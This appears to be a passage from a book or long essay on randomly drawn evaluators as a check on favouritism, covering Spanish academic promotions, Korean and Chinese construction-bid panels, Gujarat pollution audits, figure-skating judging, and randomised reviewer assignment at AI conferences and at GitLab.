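Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed the Spanish data without using candidates' later output. Their idea is that favours and information affect decisions differently. Favours lower the standard for connected candidates, so they do better at every level of published record. Information can be good or bad, so a committee that knows a candidate well will sometimes promote someone with a thin CV and sometimes reject someone with an impressive one. Its decisions will therefore look more random to anyone who sees only the CVs.

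In the simpler version of their model, each candidate has a score q based on the CV. An unconnected candidate's chance of promotion is Λ(q), where Λ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any score into a probability. A connected candidate's chance is

Λ((q + B) / s)

Here B is the bonus from favours. If the tie brings information, s is greater than 1, which pulls every score towards the middle. For associate professors, Bramoullé and Huremović estimated a B of about 0.50 and an s of about 1.19. If a candidate's CV would give her a 9 per cent chance without a tie, information alone raises it to about 13 per cent, because the committee may know something good about her and bad news could hardly lower her chance. The bonus then raises it to 18 per cent. A candidate with a 70 per cent chance would drop to 67 per cent from information alone, because any surprise about him is more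 likely to be bad, and the bonus would then raise his chance to 76 per cent.

Overall, having any tie on the committee raised the chance of promotion by 76 per cent. Information accounted for a little over a third of the effect for associate professors and no detectable part of it for full professors. One strong tie, a category that included colleagues, raised the chance of promotion by 60 per cent, and one weak tie raised it by 23 per cent.

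This matches the earlier study's findings on supervisors and co-authors, but differs on weak ties, which also seemed to bring favours to candidates for full professorships. By that stage, a candidate and an examiner who have sat on the same thesis committees may be exchanging invitations, as senior colleagues do, and the examiner can learn about the candidate from a long public record instead of through the tie.

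One weakness of the method is that it assumes everyone with a given kind of tie gets the same bonus. If some examiners push hard for their associates while others are scrupulous or hold a grudge, decisions about connected candidates will look more random even though the examiners know nothing extra about them. Some of the apparent information could therefore be uneven favouritism. The split between favours and information also depends on assuming a particular distribution for what the committee knows about unconnected candidates, and Bramoullé and Huremović prove that it cannot be recovered without such an assumption. Still, two quite different methods lead to the same conclusion, that favours were the main reason a close tie helped people become full professors. When Bramoullé and Huremović applied theirs to Italy's national qualification, which has also used drawn examiners since 2012,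 the advantage was only about 10 per cent, but nearly all of it came from favours.

Ties can help evaluators choose well in some other settings. Zinovyeva and Bagues mention studies of leading economics journals, whose editors use their connections to find papers that go on to be widely cited. An editor who prints a friend's bad paper damages her own journal, whereas the harm done when a Spanish examiner passed a weak candidate usually fell on someone else's department.

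Zinovyeva and Bagues recommend barring examiners with close ties to a candidate and keeping those who know the candidate slightly. That is easy when a panel judges one person, but a Spanish examination for full professorships had about 27 candidates. Excluding everyone who had supervised, written with or worked alongside any of them could remove much of a pool of 46. An examiner could instead sit out the discussion of his own student, but with only three posts available he could still help her by marking down her rivals. Zinovyeva and Bagues would therefore, if necessary, merge disciplines until the pools are large enough for the rule to work, although examiners would then know less about each candidate's subject.

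## Drawn evaluators of construction bids, pollution and figure skating

Merging Spain's smaller disciplines might have produced pools of one or two hundred examiners. South Korea drew the evaluators of its big public construction contracts from pools of a thousand or more, and contractors still lobbied them. Construction is a good test of whether a draw removes influence or only shifts it elsewhere, because one contract can be worth enough to pay for years of lobbying.

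### Courting ten thousand evaluators

In a design-build contract, one firm both designs and builds the project, so the client has to compare designs as well as prices. In *일괄∙대안입찰공사의 설계심의제도 개선방향*, a review of how Korea judged such bids, Park (2009) counts 110 of these and similar public contracts in 2008, worth about 65 billion won on average. The design score strongly influenced who won, so firms lobbied the people who gave it.

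In July 2003 the government tried to stop this by enlarging the pool of evaluators and splitting their work between two committees. A technical committee studied the designs and questioned the bidders in an open session. An evaluation committee, modelled on a jury, then scored them. Each client kept a list of 1,000 to 2,000 possible evaluators, and Park estimates that there were more than 10,000 nationwide. The bidders drew the names by lot on the day of the evaluation.

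Contractors responded by building relationships with the whole pool of evaluators. They even sent site managers and their staff to keep up contact, and Park warns that construction could suffer while the managers were away.

A bribe for one contract would nearly always have gone to someone who was not drawn, but a friendship with an evaluator could help a contractor on later contracts. If each of the 110 contracts in 2008 had fifteen evaluators, there were 1,650 seats that year, and an evaluator in a national pool of 10,000 had about a one-in-six chance of serving. At that rate, an evaluator had a better than even chance of serving within five years. A large contractor that bid for many projects could therefore expect to find friends on some panels. A small firm that bid once a year could not have recovered the cost of making such friends, so the large pool may have given big contractors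 a further advantage.

Drawing the evaluators so late also made their job harder. They had four or five hours to judge a huge set of drawings and specifications, and they scored every part of the design, including parts outside their field. They could not discuss the designs with the technical committee or with one another. An evaluator who cannot form a firm opinion in that time is probably easier for a friend to sway.

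### Fifty named members instead of a secret draw

In January 2010 Korea replaced the pools with standing committees. Park, Chin and Lee (2011), in *A study on the development direction and performance analysis of design review*, set out the differences:

| | Until the end of 2009 | From January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Thousands on a client's list | 70 on the central committee, 50 on each of the others |
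| Term | One contract | Two years, part-time |
| Who chose them | Bidders, by lot | The client |
| When | On the day of the evaluation | At least 20 days before |
| Names | Secret | Public |
| What each one scored | The whole design | Their own specialism |

The 27 new committees had 1,357 members altogether. Park and colleagues put the old pool at 3,000, far below the earlier estimate of 10,000, perhaps because their figure covers only one client's list.

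They surveyed 65 evaluators from client bodies and universities, along with 30 construction firms. Among respondents from the client bodies, 80 per cent thought the reviews had become fairer and 88 per cent thought they had become more transparent. Among the firms, 38 per cent took a negative view of fairness and 41 per cent saw an improvement in transparency. The firms' answers probably deserve more weight, because the evaluators were assessing a system they served in. Park had also recommended standing committees himself in 2009.

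The results varied by type of client. For central ministries, 43 per cent of respondents said fairness had improved, but for local governments 46 per cent said it had declined. Respondents most often named the client's increased influence as the main drawback. A contractor no longer had to court a pool of evaluators and could instead try to influence the officials who chose them.

The change did make lobbying cheaper. Of the roughly eighteen firms that answered the questions about cost, 94 per cent needed fewer staff to keep up regular contacts and 72 per cent spent less on them. Park and Lee (2014), in *Deduction on The Problems and Improve The Way of The Successful Bidder*, nevertheless concluded that the burden of lobbying had not improved. They argued that the government had changed who scored the bids, but that the design score still mattered about as much and the scoring worked in much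 the same way. They recommended giving more weight to price.

Both accounts could be right. A firm can spend less courting fifty people than two thousand, but each of the fifty is much more valuable to it. Neither study measured bribery or checked whether better designs won, so the evidence does not show which system led to better choices.

Some clients added their own safeguards. According to 설비건설's *LH, 입찰업체 선정과정 완전공개* (2010), the state housing corporation LH opened its reviews to outsiders and let bidders vet the evaluators after its own staff had vetted them. Vetting by bidders resembles a lawyer's right to challenge jurors, but it also lets every bidder know whom to approach. LH later gave its evaluators one-year terms, and Moon reports in *Selection of the 12th LH Technical Review Evaluation Committee* that the 2020 committee had about 350 reviews to cover, which gave members many opportunities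 to trade votes.

### How China keeps bidders away from the panel

China also draws its evaluators from large databases, but isolates them much more strictly. Beck's *A Review of China's Tangible Construction Market* describes the procedure in the buildings where Chinese cities handle public construction bids. The account is based on interviews with twenty people, nearly all officials or academics, and only one represented the bidders.

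On the day of the evaluation or the day before, a computer picks experts at random and an automated system phones them. They press 1 if they are free and 2 if they are not. The call gives them only the time and place. At the evaluation area, a fingerprint reader checks their identity and shows them which room to go to. Anyone more than half an hour late loses the seat, and the computer draws a substitute who lives close enough to arrive within thirty minutes.

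The experts meet one another and learn what they are judging only once they are inside. The bids carry no company names, and supervisors watch by video. If the experts have a question, they telephone the bidder, who waits in a booth outside, and the whole panel hears the call. Nobody may leave until the panel decides, even if it has to stay overnight. The panel names the best three bids, and the buyer is supposed to choose the top one. An expert who reports signs of collusion between bidders receives a fifth of the deposit if investigators confirm the collusion.

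This comes close to the sequestration that Delannoi and colleagues recommended. Paul French, a business writer in Shanghai, described a similar system in Chengdu in about 2009 and compared the panel to a British jury. He also noted that the system doesn't stop firms from agreeing among themselves who will win before anyone draws a panel.

Beck found other weak points earlier in the process. The buyer decides which firms may bid, and the interviewees gave differing accounts of how this worked. In busy periods the larger centres ran out of evaluation rooms, so the panel could not start as soon as officials had opened the bids. During the wait the bidders already knew one another's offers, and a firm that expected to lose might see a bribe as its only chance.

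The current national rules, *评标专家和评标专家库管理办法*, took effect on 1 January 2025. They require buyers to draw experts at random whenever the law makes a tender compulsory. Each database must hold at least 2,000 experts. Every expert needs eight years' experience, a senior professional title or equivalent skill, and a recommendation from their employer, which gives companies some say over the pool. If a project is too complex for randomly drawn experts, the buyer may name the evaluators directly but must report this to the regulator.

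A pool of 2,000 is about the size of the lists that Korean contractors managed to cultivate. The Chinese rules partly address this danger. Database managers must assess how long experts have been listed and how often they serve, and can then draw them less often or require a gap between draws. Experts remain liable for their evaluations for life.

Provinces are also spreading panels over several places. In Anhui, where the provincial database has 22,000 experts, members of one panel may work in different cities, according to Huanqiu. A draft from the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission, *北京市工程建设领域远程异地评标管理办法（试行）*, would let buyers draw experts from several provinces for the same tender. A local contractor is less likely to know the members of such a panel, although national firms may still have contacts in every province.

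Better isolation does not make the experts reliable. Nanjing penalised its evaluators 357 times in 2025, according to the Nanjing Urban-Rural Construction Commission's *2025年南京市房屋建筑和市政基础设施评标专家日常考核情况公布*. About 290 of the penalties were for arriving late or without the right identification, and most of the others were for absence or mistakes. Only one expert had brought a communication device into the evaluation area. These were routine checks, so they provide little evidence about bribery.

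### Scoring rules written for one bidder

In *Rigging the Scores*, the World Bank economist Qianmiao Chen (2024) looked for scoring rules that officials had written to suit one firm. The data covered more than 300,000 public procurement projects in one Chinese province from 2006 to January 2021. Most of the auctions tested were for goods and services, and about 9 per cent were for construction.

In these auctions, a panel of at least five randomly drawn experts gives each bid points for quality and price, up to a total of 100. For construction and services, the law requires price to carry between 10 and 30 points, so most of the points are for quality. The buyer, or an agent working for it, writes the quality criteria before the auction begins.

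Chen describes a 2013 auction for organic fertiliser that drew three bidders, the legal minimum. Their prices were almost the same, but the winner got 68.4 of the 70 points for quality and the others got 21.2 and 17.2. The local official in charge later confessed that he had shaped the scoring rules to suit the winner. The firm admitted promising him 5 per cent of the contract. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

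Two patterns suggested that this was common. About 61 per cent of auctions had exactly three bidders, and in those auctions the winner rarely won narrowly. In a competitive auction, a firm can raise its score only by cutting its price or offering more, and both cost money, so it has no reason to score far above the best rival it expects to face.

Chen's test begins by estimating the highest score each bidder could have reached without making a loss, which she calls its pseudotype, k:

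k = s + G(s) / ((n − 1) × g(s))

Here s is the firm's actual score and n is the number of bidders. G(s) is the share of scores below s in comparable auctions, and g(s) is how densely scores cluster around s. Suppose a firm scores 80 in a three-bidder auction. If 60 per cent of comparable scores are lower and 5 per cent fall in each one-point interval around 80, k is 80 + 0.6 / (2 × 0.05), or 86. The firm has kept back six points' worth of effort as profit, and would have kept back less if more rivals had scores just below its own.

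If an auction is competitive, the winning score should equal the expected pseudotype of the strongest rival. Chen compares the losers' average pseudotype in each auction with the average expected in a competitive auction with the same winning score. In the fertiliser case, the losers' average was 53.9 and the expected average was 90.7, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Corrupt auctions distort the first estimates, so Chen removes the auctions that fail the test, estimates the pseudotypes again from the rest and repeats the process.

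About 65 per cent of auctions failed the test, including 70 per cent of those with three bidders and 48 per cent of those with five. The loose threshold would flag some honest auctions by chance, and correcting for this lowered the overall figure to 57 per cent. A different method, which estimated the share of corrupt auctions in whole groups, gave 61 per cent.

Large gaps between scores could have other causes. Firms might have colluded without any official's help, but Chen found that 86 per cent of pairs of firms had bid in the same auction at most twice, which would be unusual for a stable cartel. Bribed evaluators could also produce a large gap by marking down good bids, and the scores alone are not enough to rule that out.

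To check the explanation, Chen asked five experts from the province's evaluation database to read the tender documents for 500 randomly chosen projects. The experts did not know who had bid or won, and none had evaluated the projects they read. In one tender for surveillance cameras, the expert noticed that the buyer required a high-level security certificate that the job did not need and test reports that only one manufacturer could supply. The winner closely matched the firm the expert had described.

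The statistical test flagged 349 of the 500 projects. The experts found suspicious rules in 317 of these, or 91 per cent, but in only 38 per cent of the projects that passed. This difference is stronger evidence for the test than the 91 per cent alone, because the experts found suspicious rules in 75 per cent of all the projects. Because they had seen only the documents, their answers support Chen's view that the manipulation usually began with the rules. Needless requirements can also come from carelessness or excessive caution, so 65 per cent is better read as the share of auctions with signs of rigging than as the share that involved bribes.

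The experts in this exercise came from the same database as evaluators of real bids. They could recognise a tender written for one firm, but real panels must apply the published criteria. The 2025 national rules penalise experts who depart from those criteria, although they also require experts to report violations they find. By the time a drawn panel sees the tender's criteria, honest competitors may have read them and decided not to bid.

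Chen therefore simulated using experts differently, with anonymous reviewers checking the tender documents before the auction and the buyer removing any needless requirements. In the simulation, winning prices fell by 18 per cent and quality rose by 3 per cent. Social welfare, measured by the scores, rose by 11 per cent, or 10 per cent in the later version, *Rigging the Scores* (2025). About 70 per cent of the gain came from more competitive bidding and the rest from additional bidders. The simulation assumes that the reviewers would find the needless requirements and that nobody would influence the reviewers beforehand.

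The government has so far put more emphasis on the buyer. NDRC's *招标人主体责任履行指引* (2025), guidelines from the national planning commission and seven other bodies, makes buyers primarily responsible for the integrity of their tenders. This clarifies an honest buyer's duty, but in Chen's account the rules are often rigged by the buyer's own officials. Competition increased after criminal investigations but then fell back.

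Chen did not compare drawn panels with appointed ones, so these findings don't show that drawing the evaluators was useless. Officials may have turned to manipulating the scoring rules because the draw had made evaluators harder to bribe. If so, the draw shifted corruption from the evaluators to the scoring rules without reducing it much.

### Who chooses and pays the pollution auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers combined random assignment with changes to the evaluators' rewards. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly reports from independent auditors, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently no longer took all the measurements.

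Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years with the state's pollution regulator. Of the 473 plants in the sample, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, 240 kept the existing system. The other 233 had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

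Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The errors were especially large for airborne particles. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

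The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also had average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for serious violations.

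Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This supports the argument that rewards can matter more than who holds the post.

The experiment cannot show how much the random assignment of auditors contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Auditors with a fixed fee could still have taken side payments, which are easier to arrange when the plant picks the auditor. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept winning business despite the repeat measurements. A randomly assigned auditor would still have had to skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. There is some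 evidence, though not from the experiment's random comparison, that the second-year bonus improved reporting further.

It is also unclear whether the assignment had to be random, because Duflo and colleagues did not compare it with an official choosing the auditors. Either method would have stopped the plants from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one.

Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's later national rules on environmental auditors also assign projects at random. Mongabay India says that companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. India could therefore adopt random assignment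 without the central fund, a combination the Gujarat experiment did not test. Regulators must also act on honest reports, and nearly half the posts in India's state pollution boards were vacant in 2025.

### Drawing marks instead of judges

Figure skating introduced a draw after a vote-trading scandal. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said her federation had pressured her to favour a Russian pair in return for help for French ice dancers, though she later withdrew the statement. The International Skating Union responded by having a computer choose at random which judges' marks would count and hiding which judge gave which mark. The national federations still chose the judges.

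Both changes should make a traded vote less valuable. If twelve judges sit and only nine of their marks count, a promised mark has a one-in-four chance of not counting, and the judge who asked for it cannot check whether the other judge kept her word. But the same secrecy stops journalists and statisticians from identifying biased judges.

The draw also makes the result depend partly on luck. If seven of the twelve judges prefer one skater and five prefer another, a majority of nine judges drawn at random will prefer the second skater 16 per cent of the time.

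The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that having a judge from their own country helped skaters slightly more after the reform than before. His measure combines a judge's own national bias with any votes traded with other judges, so it cannot show whether one fell while the other rose. The union also changed other parts of its scoring system, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the secrecy or the draw. Still, the result gives no sign that either reduced favouritism.

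Zitzewitz had earlier compared figure skating with ski jumping, where judges also favour athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, the other judges tended to offset a colleague's bias by marking the favoured athlete lower, but figure-skating judges seemed to vote in blocs and trade votes. Both sports discarded extreme marks. This may have encouraged vote trading in figure skating, because a judge who inflates a mark alone will probably have it discarded and so needs allies.

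The two sports also differed in who chose the judges. In Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014), Zitzewitz says ski jumping's international federation selected the least biased judges for competitions like the Olympics, while figure skating's national federations selected the most biased. Favouring their own country's athletes therefore improved figure-skating judges' chances of going to the Olympics but harmed those of ski-jumping judges.

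This comparison favours careful appointment over a draw, at least where the appointing body has no favourite among the competitors and can see how each judge has marked in the past. The sports also differ in other ways. For example, a ski jumper's distance counts as well as the judges' marks for style. But figure skating's draw could only select among marks from judges whom the national federations had already chosen.

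## Random allocation of conference papers and code changes to reviewers

Figure skating used chance after the judges had given their marks. Some computer-science conferences use it earlier, when assigning papers to reviewers. They have already recruited the reviewers, so this is random allocation rather than a panel drawn by lot. Software companies do something similar with code changes, though mostly for a different reason.

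### Scores and bids

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on artificial intelligence, received 21,575 papers in 2025 and had 20,518 reviewers, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That is too many to match by hand, so a computer assigns the papers to reviewers.

The computer starts from a similarity score, a number that estimates how well a reviewer's expertise fits a paper. Reviewers also look through titles and abstracts and bid for the papers they would like to read. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, give the basic formula from AAAI 2022, another large AI conference:

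S = (0.75 × T + 0.25 × K)^(1/B)

T measures how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's publications, and K measures how much their chosen subject areas overlap. Both run from 0 to 1. B depends on the reviewer's bid and was 0.05 for "not willing", 1 for no bid and 4 for "eager".

Suppose two reviewers could take a paper on robot navigation. One fits it well, scoring 0.7 before bids are counted, but hasn't bid. The other scores only 0.3 but bids "eager", which raises her score to 0.74 and puts her ahead. Conferences give bids this much influence because comparing texts is an unreliable way to measure expertise, and because reviewers know what they want to read.

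The computer then looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Every paper must get its full number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers or any paper with which they have a declared conflict of interest.

Given the same scores, this procedure normally produces the same assignment every time. A reviewer whose bid puts her ahead of the other reviewers can therefore be nearly certain of getting the paper she wants. She may want it because a friend wrote it, or because she hopes to get it rejected. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, call bidding for a paper in order to reject it "torpedo reviewing". They quote a complaint that two or three hostile reviewers out of hundreds could keep a new line of research from being published by bidding for every paper on it.

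The choice of reviewers matters a great deal to authors. In 2014 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected almost 60 per cent of the papers that the other accepted.

### Collusion rings

In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research*, Littman (2021), a computer scientist who had helped to organise several big conferences, mentioned that experiment and described a group of authors who had secretly agreed to review one another's papers favourably. They hid their connections and bid on one another's papers to be assigned them. Some colluders sent threatening emails to honest reviewers. Because conferences accept a limited number of papers, each paper that got in this way displaced another.

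This is vote trading, and conferences make it easy because the same people are authors and reviewers at the same time. Two people can exchange favourable reviews in the same month, whereas a Spanish professor who did a colleague a favour might have waited years for its return.

The NeurIPS chairs wrote that collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts had led them to rely less on bids and more on text matching in 2025. They thought this probably added a different kind of noise to the reviews, but considered the trade-off worthwhile. NeurIPS still told reviewers for its 2026 datasets track that bids were an important input to the matching.

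Penalties have also become harsher. The handbook from NeurIPS (2026) says a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. Colluders now face rejection of all their papers, and the organisers may inform the colluders' employers and other conferences. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, warns that ICML may reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote an offending paper, including senior co-authors who knew nothing about the collusion.

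Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, report that strangers now recruit one another for such deals on public social media. In their simulated conference, a deal between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so it would not have shown up in a conference's published statistics.

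During the 2026 reviews for ICLR, another big AI conference, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles the reviews, and published the names of authors and reviewers for a large share of the papers (ICLR, 2026). The organisers immediately received reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion. They reset the scores to what they had been before authors replied to the reviews, closed the discussions and gave every paper a new area chair, the senior volunteer who weighs the reviews. They also banned the offenders who belonged to the ICLR community and rejected their papers.

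However a conference assigns its reviewers, it can't keep people from approaching them once their names are public. Delannoi and colleagues wanted to prevent such approaches by sequestering a panel after the draw. The ICLR organisers were reassured to find that papers with similar reviews had about the same chance of acceptance as in earlier years. This suggests the new area chairs did their job, but Xing and Brian's simulation is a reason not to treat it as evidence that no deals succeeded.

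Collusion remains possible despite all these measures, and nobody knows how common it is. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) had to test its detection method on invented cases, because conferences keep review data confidential and no set of confirmed cases exists. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* found that popular fraud-detection tools could not reliably identify collusion from bids.

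### A ceiling on every pair

Jecmen and colleagues proposed a way to limit the damage without identifying anyone. The conference caps the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. The computer then assigns the papers in two steps.

In the first step, it chooses a probability F for every pair of reviewer r and paper p, so as to maximise the expected total score:

maximise Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p)

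The probabilities for each paper must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and each reviewer's probabilities must add up to no more than her maximum load. No single probability may exceed the ceiling, which organisers can set lower for pairs that worry them, such as a reviewer and an author who used to work together.

Suppose three reviewers, Ann, Ben and Cara, must each take one of three papers. Each has a score of 1.0 for the paper closest to her or his own work and 0.6 for the other two. The best fixed match gives everyone their closest paper and scores 3.0. With a ceiling of 0.5, one of the best solutions is:

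| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cara | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each paper has a 50 per cent chance of getting a reviewer who scores 1.0 and a 50 per cent chance of getting one who scores 0.6, so its expected score is 0.8. The expected total for the three papers is 2.4, which is 80 per cent of the total under the best fixed match.

The second step turns these probabilities into an actual assignment. The computer settles the pairs together, because tossing a separate coin for each paper could leave Ann with two papers and Cara with none. It looks for a loop of undecided pairs, in which each pair shares a reviewer or a paper with the next. It raises every second probability in the loop and lowers the others by the same amount, until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which set to raise, with odds that keep every pair's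 overall chance at the value from the first step. It repeats this until it has settled every pair.

In the example, all six undecided pairs form one loop, so a single toss decides them all. Half the time, everyone gets their closest paper, for a total of 3.0. The other half, Ann gets paper 2, Ben gets paper 3 and Cara gets paper 1, for a total of 1.8, so the average is 2.4.

Each further cut of 0.1 in the ceiling would lower the expected score by another 0.12 points. The lowest possible ceiling is one-third, where all nine pairs are equally likely and the expected score is 2.2. The match is then a pure lottery that ignores expertise. Stone argued that a lottery excludes good reasons along with bad ones, and the ceiling lets a conference decide how much of each to exclude.

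### What the ceiling costs and what it prevents

Real conferences lose less than the example suggests. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. A ceiling of 50 per cent still gave 90.8 per cent of the best possible total score. At three reviews per paper and up to six papers per reviewer, the conference needed 2,733 reviews, and its reviewers could have written 14,610. Most papers therefore probably had several almost equally suitable reviewers.

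Small reviewer pools allow less randomness. One of the other data sets had only 24 reviewers, too few for a 10 per cent ceiling on each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper. Each paper needed three reviewers, but under that ceiling it would have received at most 2.4 on average.

Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer bidding to get a particular paper. Under the usual fixed match, the reviewer whose work was eighth most similar to the paper never got it without bidding, but was certain to get it with the right bids. The reviewer ranked hundredth had a more than one-in-four chance if they bid. Under the new random match, no reviewer's chance exceeded 50 per cent. This did not help against reviewers whose work was least similar to the paper, since their chances were already below 50 per cent. Their chances occasionally rose slightly, because the random match spreads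 each paper over more people.

The ceiling limits each pairing of a reviewer with a paper separately. In the example, Ann and Ben both get their closest papers half the time, although two independent coin tosses would produce that result only a quarter of the time. So if two reviewers hope to swap good reviews, a 50 per cent ceiling guarantees only that they will get each other's papers no more than half the time.

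Xing and Brian think randomness also weakens trust between colluders. Two strangers who make a deal can't see each other's bids. If a reviewer doesn't get his partner's paper, he may have broken his promise or just been unlucky, and random matching makes bad luck a much more plausible excuse. The secrecy in figure skating had the same purpose. This argument rests on a mathematical model, and nobody has tested it on real colluders yet.

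A conference can also forbid review cycles, a suspicious pattern in which each reviewer judges a paper by the next and the last judges a paper by the first. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to find assignments without them. Direct swaps between two people are the simplest cycles to exclude, and Xing and Brian note that longer ones are harder. Unlike the ceiling, a ban on cycles does not limit torpedo reviewing.

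Jecmen and colleagues' method can also keep close associates from reviewing the same paper, like an affiliation cap of one applied to thousands of small panels at once. When they divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15 and allowed at most one from each group on a paper, the total score did not fall any further. With three groups of 811, it fell by less than 1 per cent. However, they formed these groups at random. Real colleagues often work on the same topics, so keeping them apart would probably lower the score more. The method also works only if the groups don't overlap. If organisers want to separate any pairs they choose, such as people who have ever written a paper together, the problem is in general too hard to solve efficiently.

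### Where conferences have used it

OpenReview has offered the method since 2021. That year a workshop on differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, used it to assign 95 papers to 35 reviewers, with a ceiling of 50 per cent. AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. Saveski and colleagues studied a stage of the 2022 reviews in which each of 8,450 papers went to one of 3,145 senior reviewers, with a ceiling of 52 per cent.

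NeurIPS first used a random assignment in 2024, as Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe. Their version keeps the ceiling and adds a penalty for high probabilities. With a ceiling alone, a reviewer who scores slightly higher than a rival gets the highest probability allowed. The penalty splits the probability more evenly between the two. They also required at least as many good matches as the version without the penalty would have produced.

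The randomised assignment kept 98 per cent of the best possible score and about tripled the number of reviewer-paper pairs that could have occurred, from 62,916 to 191,266. But some pairs still had a 90 per cent chance of occurring, and on average a paper's most likely reviewer had an 86 per cent chance of getting it. The organisers stayed close to the fixed assignment because this was their first attempt. These settings gave only weak protection against collusion, since a reviewer with a 90 per cent chance of getting a friend's paper has little reason not to try.

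### Learning from the random matches

A conference that always uses the fixed match cannot learn how other matches would have turned out. Random assignment produces some of these, and Saveski and colleagues used them to estimate how different assignment rules would have performed. They measured quality by asking reviewers to rate their own expertise on each paper.

Their basic estimate for a new rule is

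(1 / N) × Σ Y × (P_new / P_used)

where N is the number of reviews and Y is a reviewer's rating. P_used is the chance the pair had under the rule that the conference used, and P_new is its chance under the new one. Suppose Ann had a 50 per cent chance of getting a paper, and would certainly get it under a fixed match. If she did get it, her rating counts twice. Across thousands of papers, about half of such pairs come up, and the double counting makes up for the half that don't.

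The formula fails for pairs that could not be assigned under the old rule, because there are no reviews from them. Saveski and colleagues estimated ranges for these pairs instead of single figures. One way was to assume that a reviewer who does better on every part of the score has at least as much expertise. Among the pairs they could check, this held about 80 per cent of the time at the workshop and 76 per cent at AAAI, so it is a reasonable but imperfect guide. Another way was to assume that pairs with very similar scores have similar expertise.

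At both venues, they estimated that a fixed match would have raised reviewers' expertise only slightly, if at all. Jecmen and colleagues reported a loss of about 9 per cent in similarity scores, which only predict expertise. The loss in expertise itself seems to be smaller, presumably because the scores are too crude to distinguish between good reviewers. NeurIPS could therefore probably have set its ceiling well below 90 per cent without much harm.

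The findings on bids are mixed. At the workshop, giving more weight to text and less to bids would have assigned papers to reviewers with more expertise, which supports the change NeurIPS made in 2025. At AAAI, some evidence suggests that giving more weight to positive bids would have helped slightly.

All of this depends on reviewers' opinions of their own expertise, and a dishonest reviewer can claim to be an expert. It also concerns only the drawbacks of randomness. Jecmen and colleagues say that nobody can measure how much manipulation their method prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are manipulating their assignments. The ceiling certainly limits anyone's chance of getting a chosen paper, but nobody knows how many bad decisions it has prevented. It also has no effect on reviewers' later discussion of a paper, in which they may simply follow whoever speaks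 first.

### Reviewer roulette

Software companies have their own form of peer review. Before an engineer's change goes into the shared code, at least one colleague checks it for mistakes. The engineer often chooses that colleague, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors.

In 2018 GitLab, which makes software for managing code, introduced a tool called Reviewer Roulette that suggested a colleague at random as reviewer. GitLab's *play reviewer roulette* (2018) presents the tool mainly as a way to share work and knowledge. Experienced reviewers would get a rest, newer ones would get practice, and more people would learn about unfamiliar parts of the code. The post also mentions reducing any unconscious bias an author might have towards particular reviewers.

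GitLab's *Reviewer Roulette* (2019) describes how, before random selection, engineers kept going back to the reviewers they were used to. As a result, the people who had been there longest got the most work, and knowledge stayed with a few individuals. If a quarter of the reviewers do half the reviews, each of them does, on average, three times as many as each of the others.

The first version of the tool didn't solve this. Engineers had to open a chat program to use it, and it was often broken, so many stopped using it and some reviews remained very unevenly shared. GitLab then built the draw into the page where engineers submit their changes, so that a suggestion appeared automatically. The 2019 post says the new version works very well but gives no measurements.

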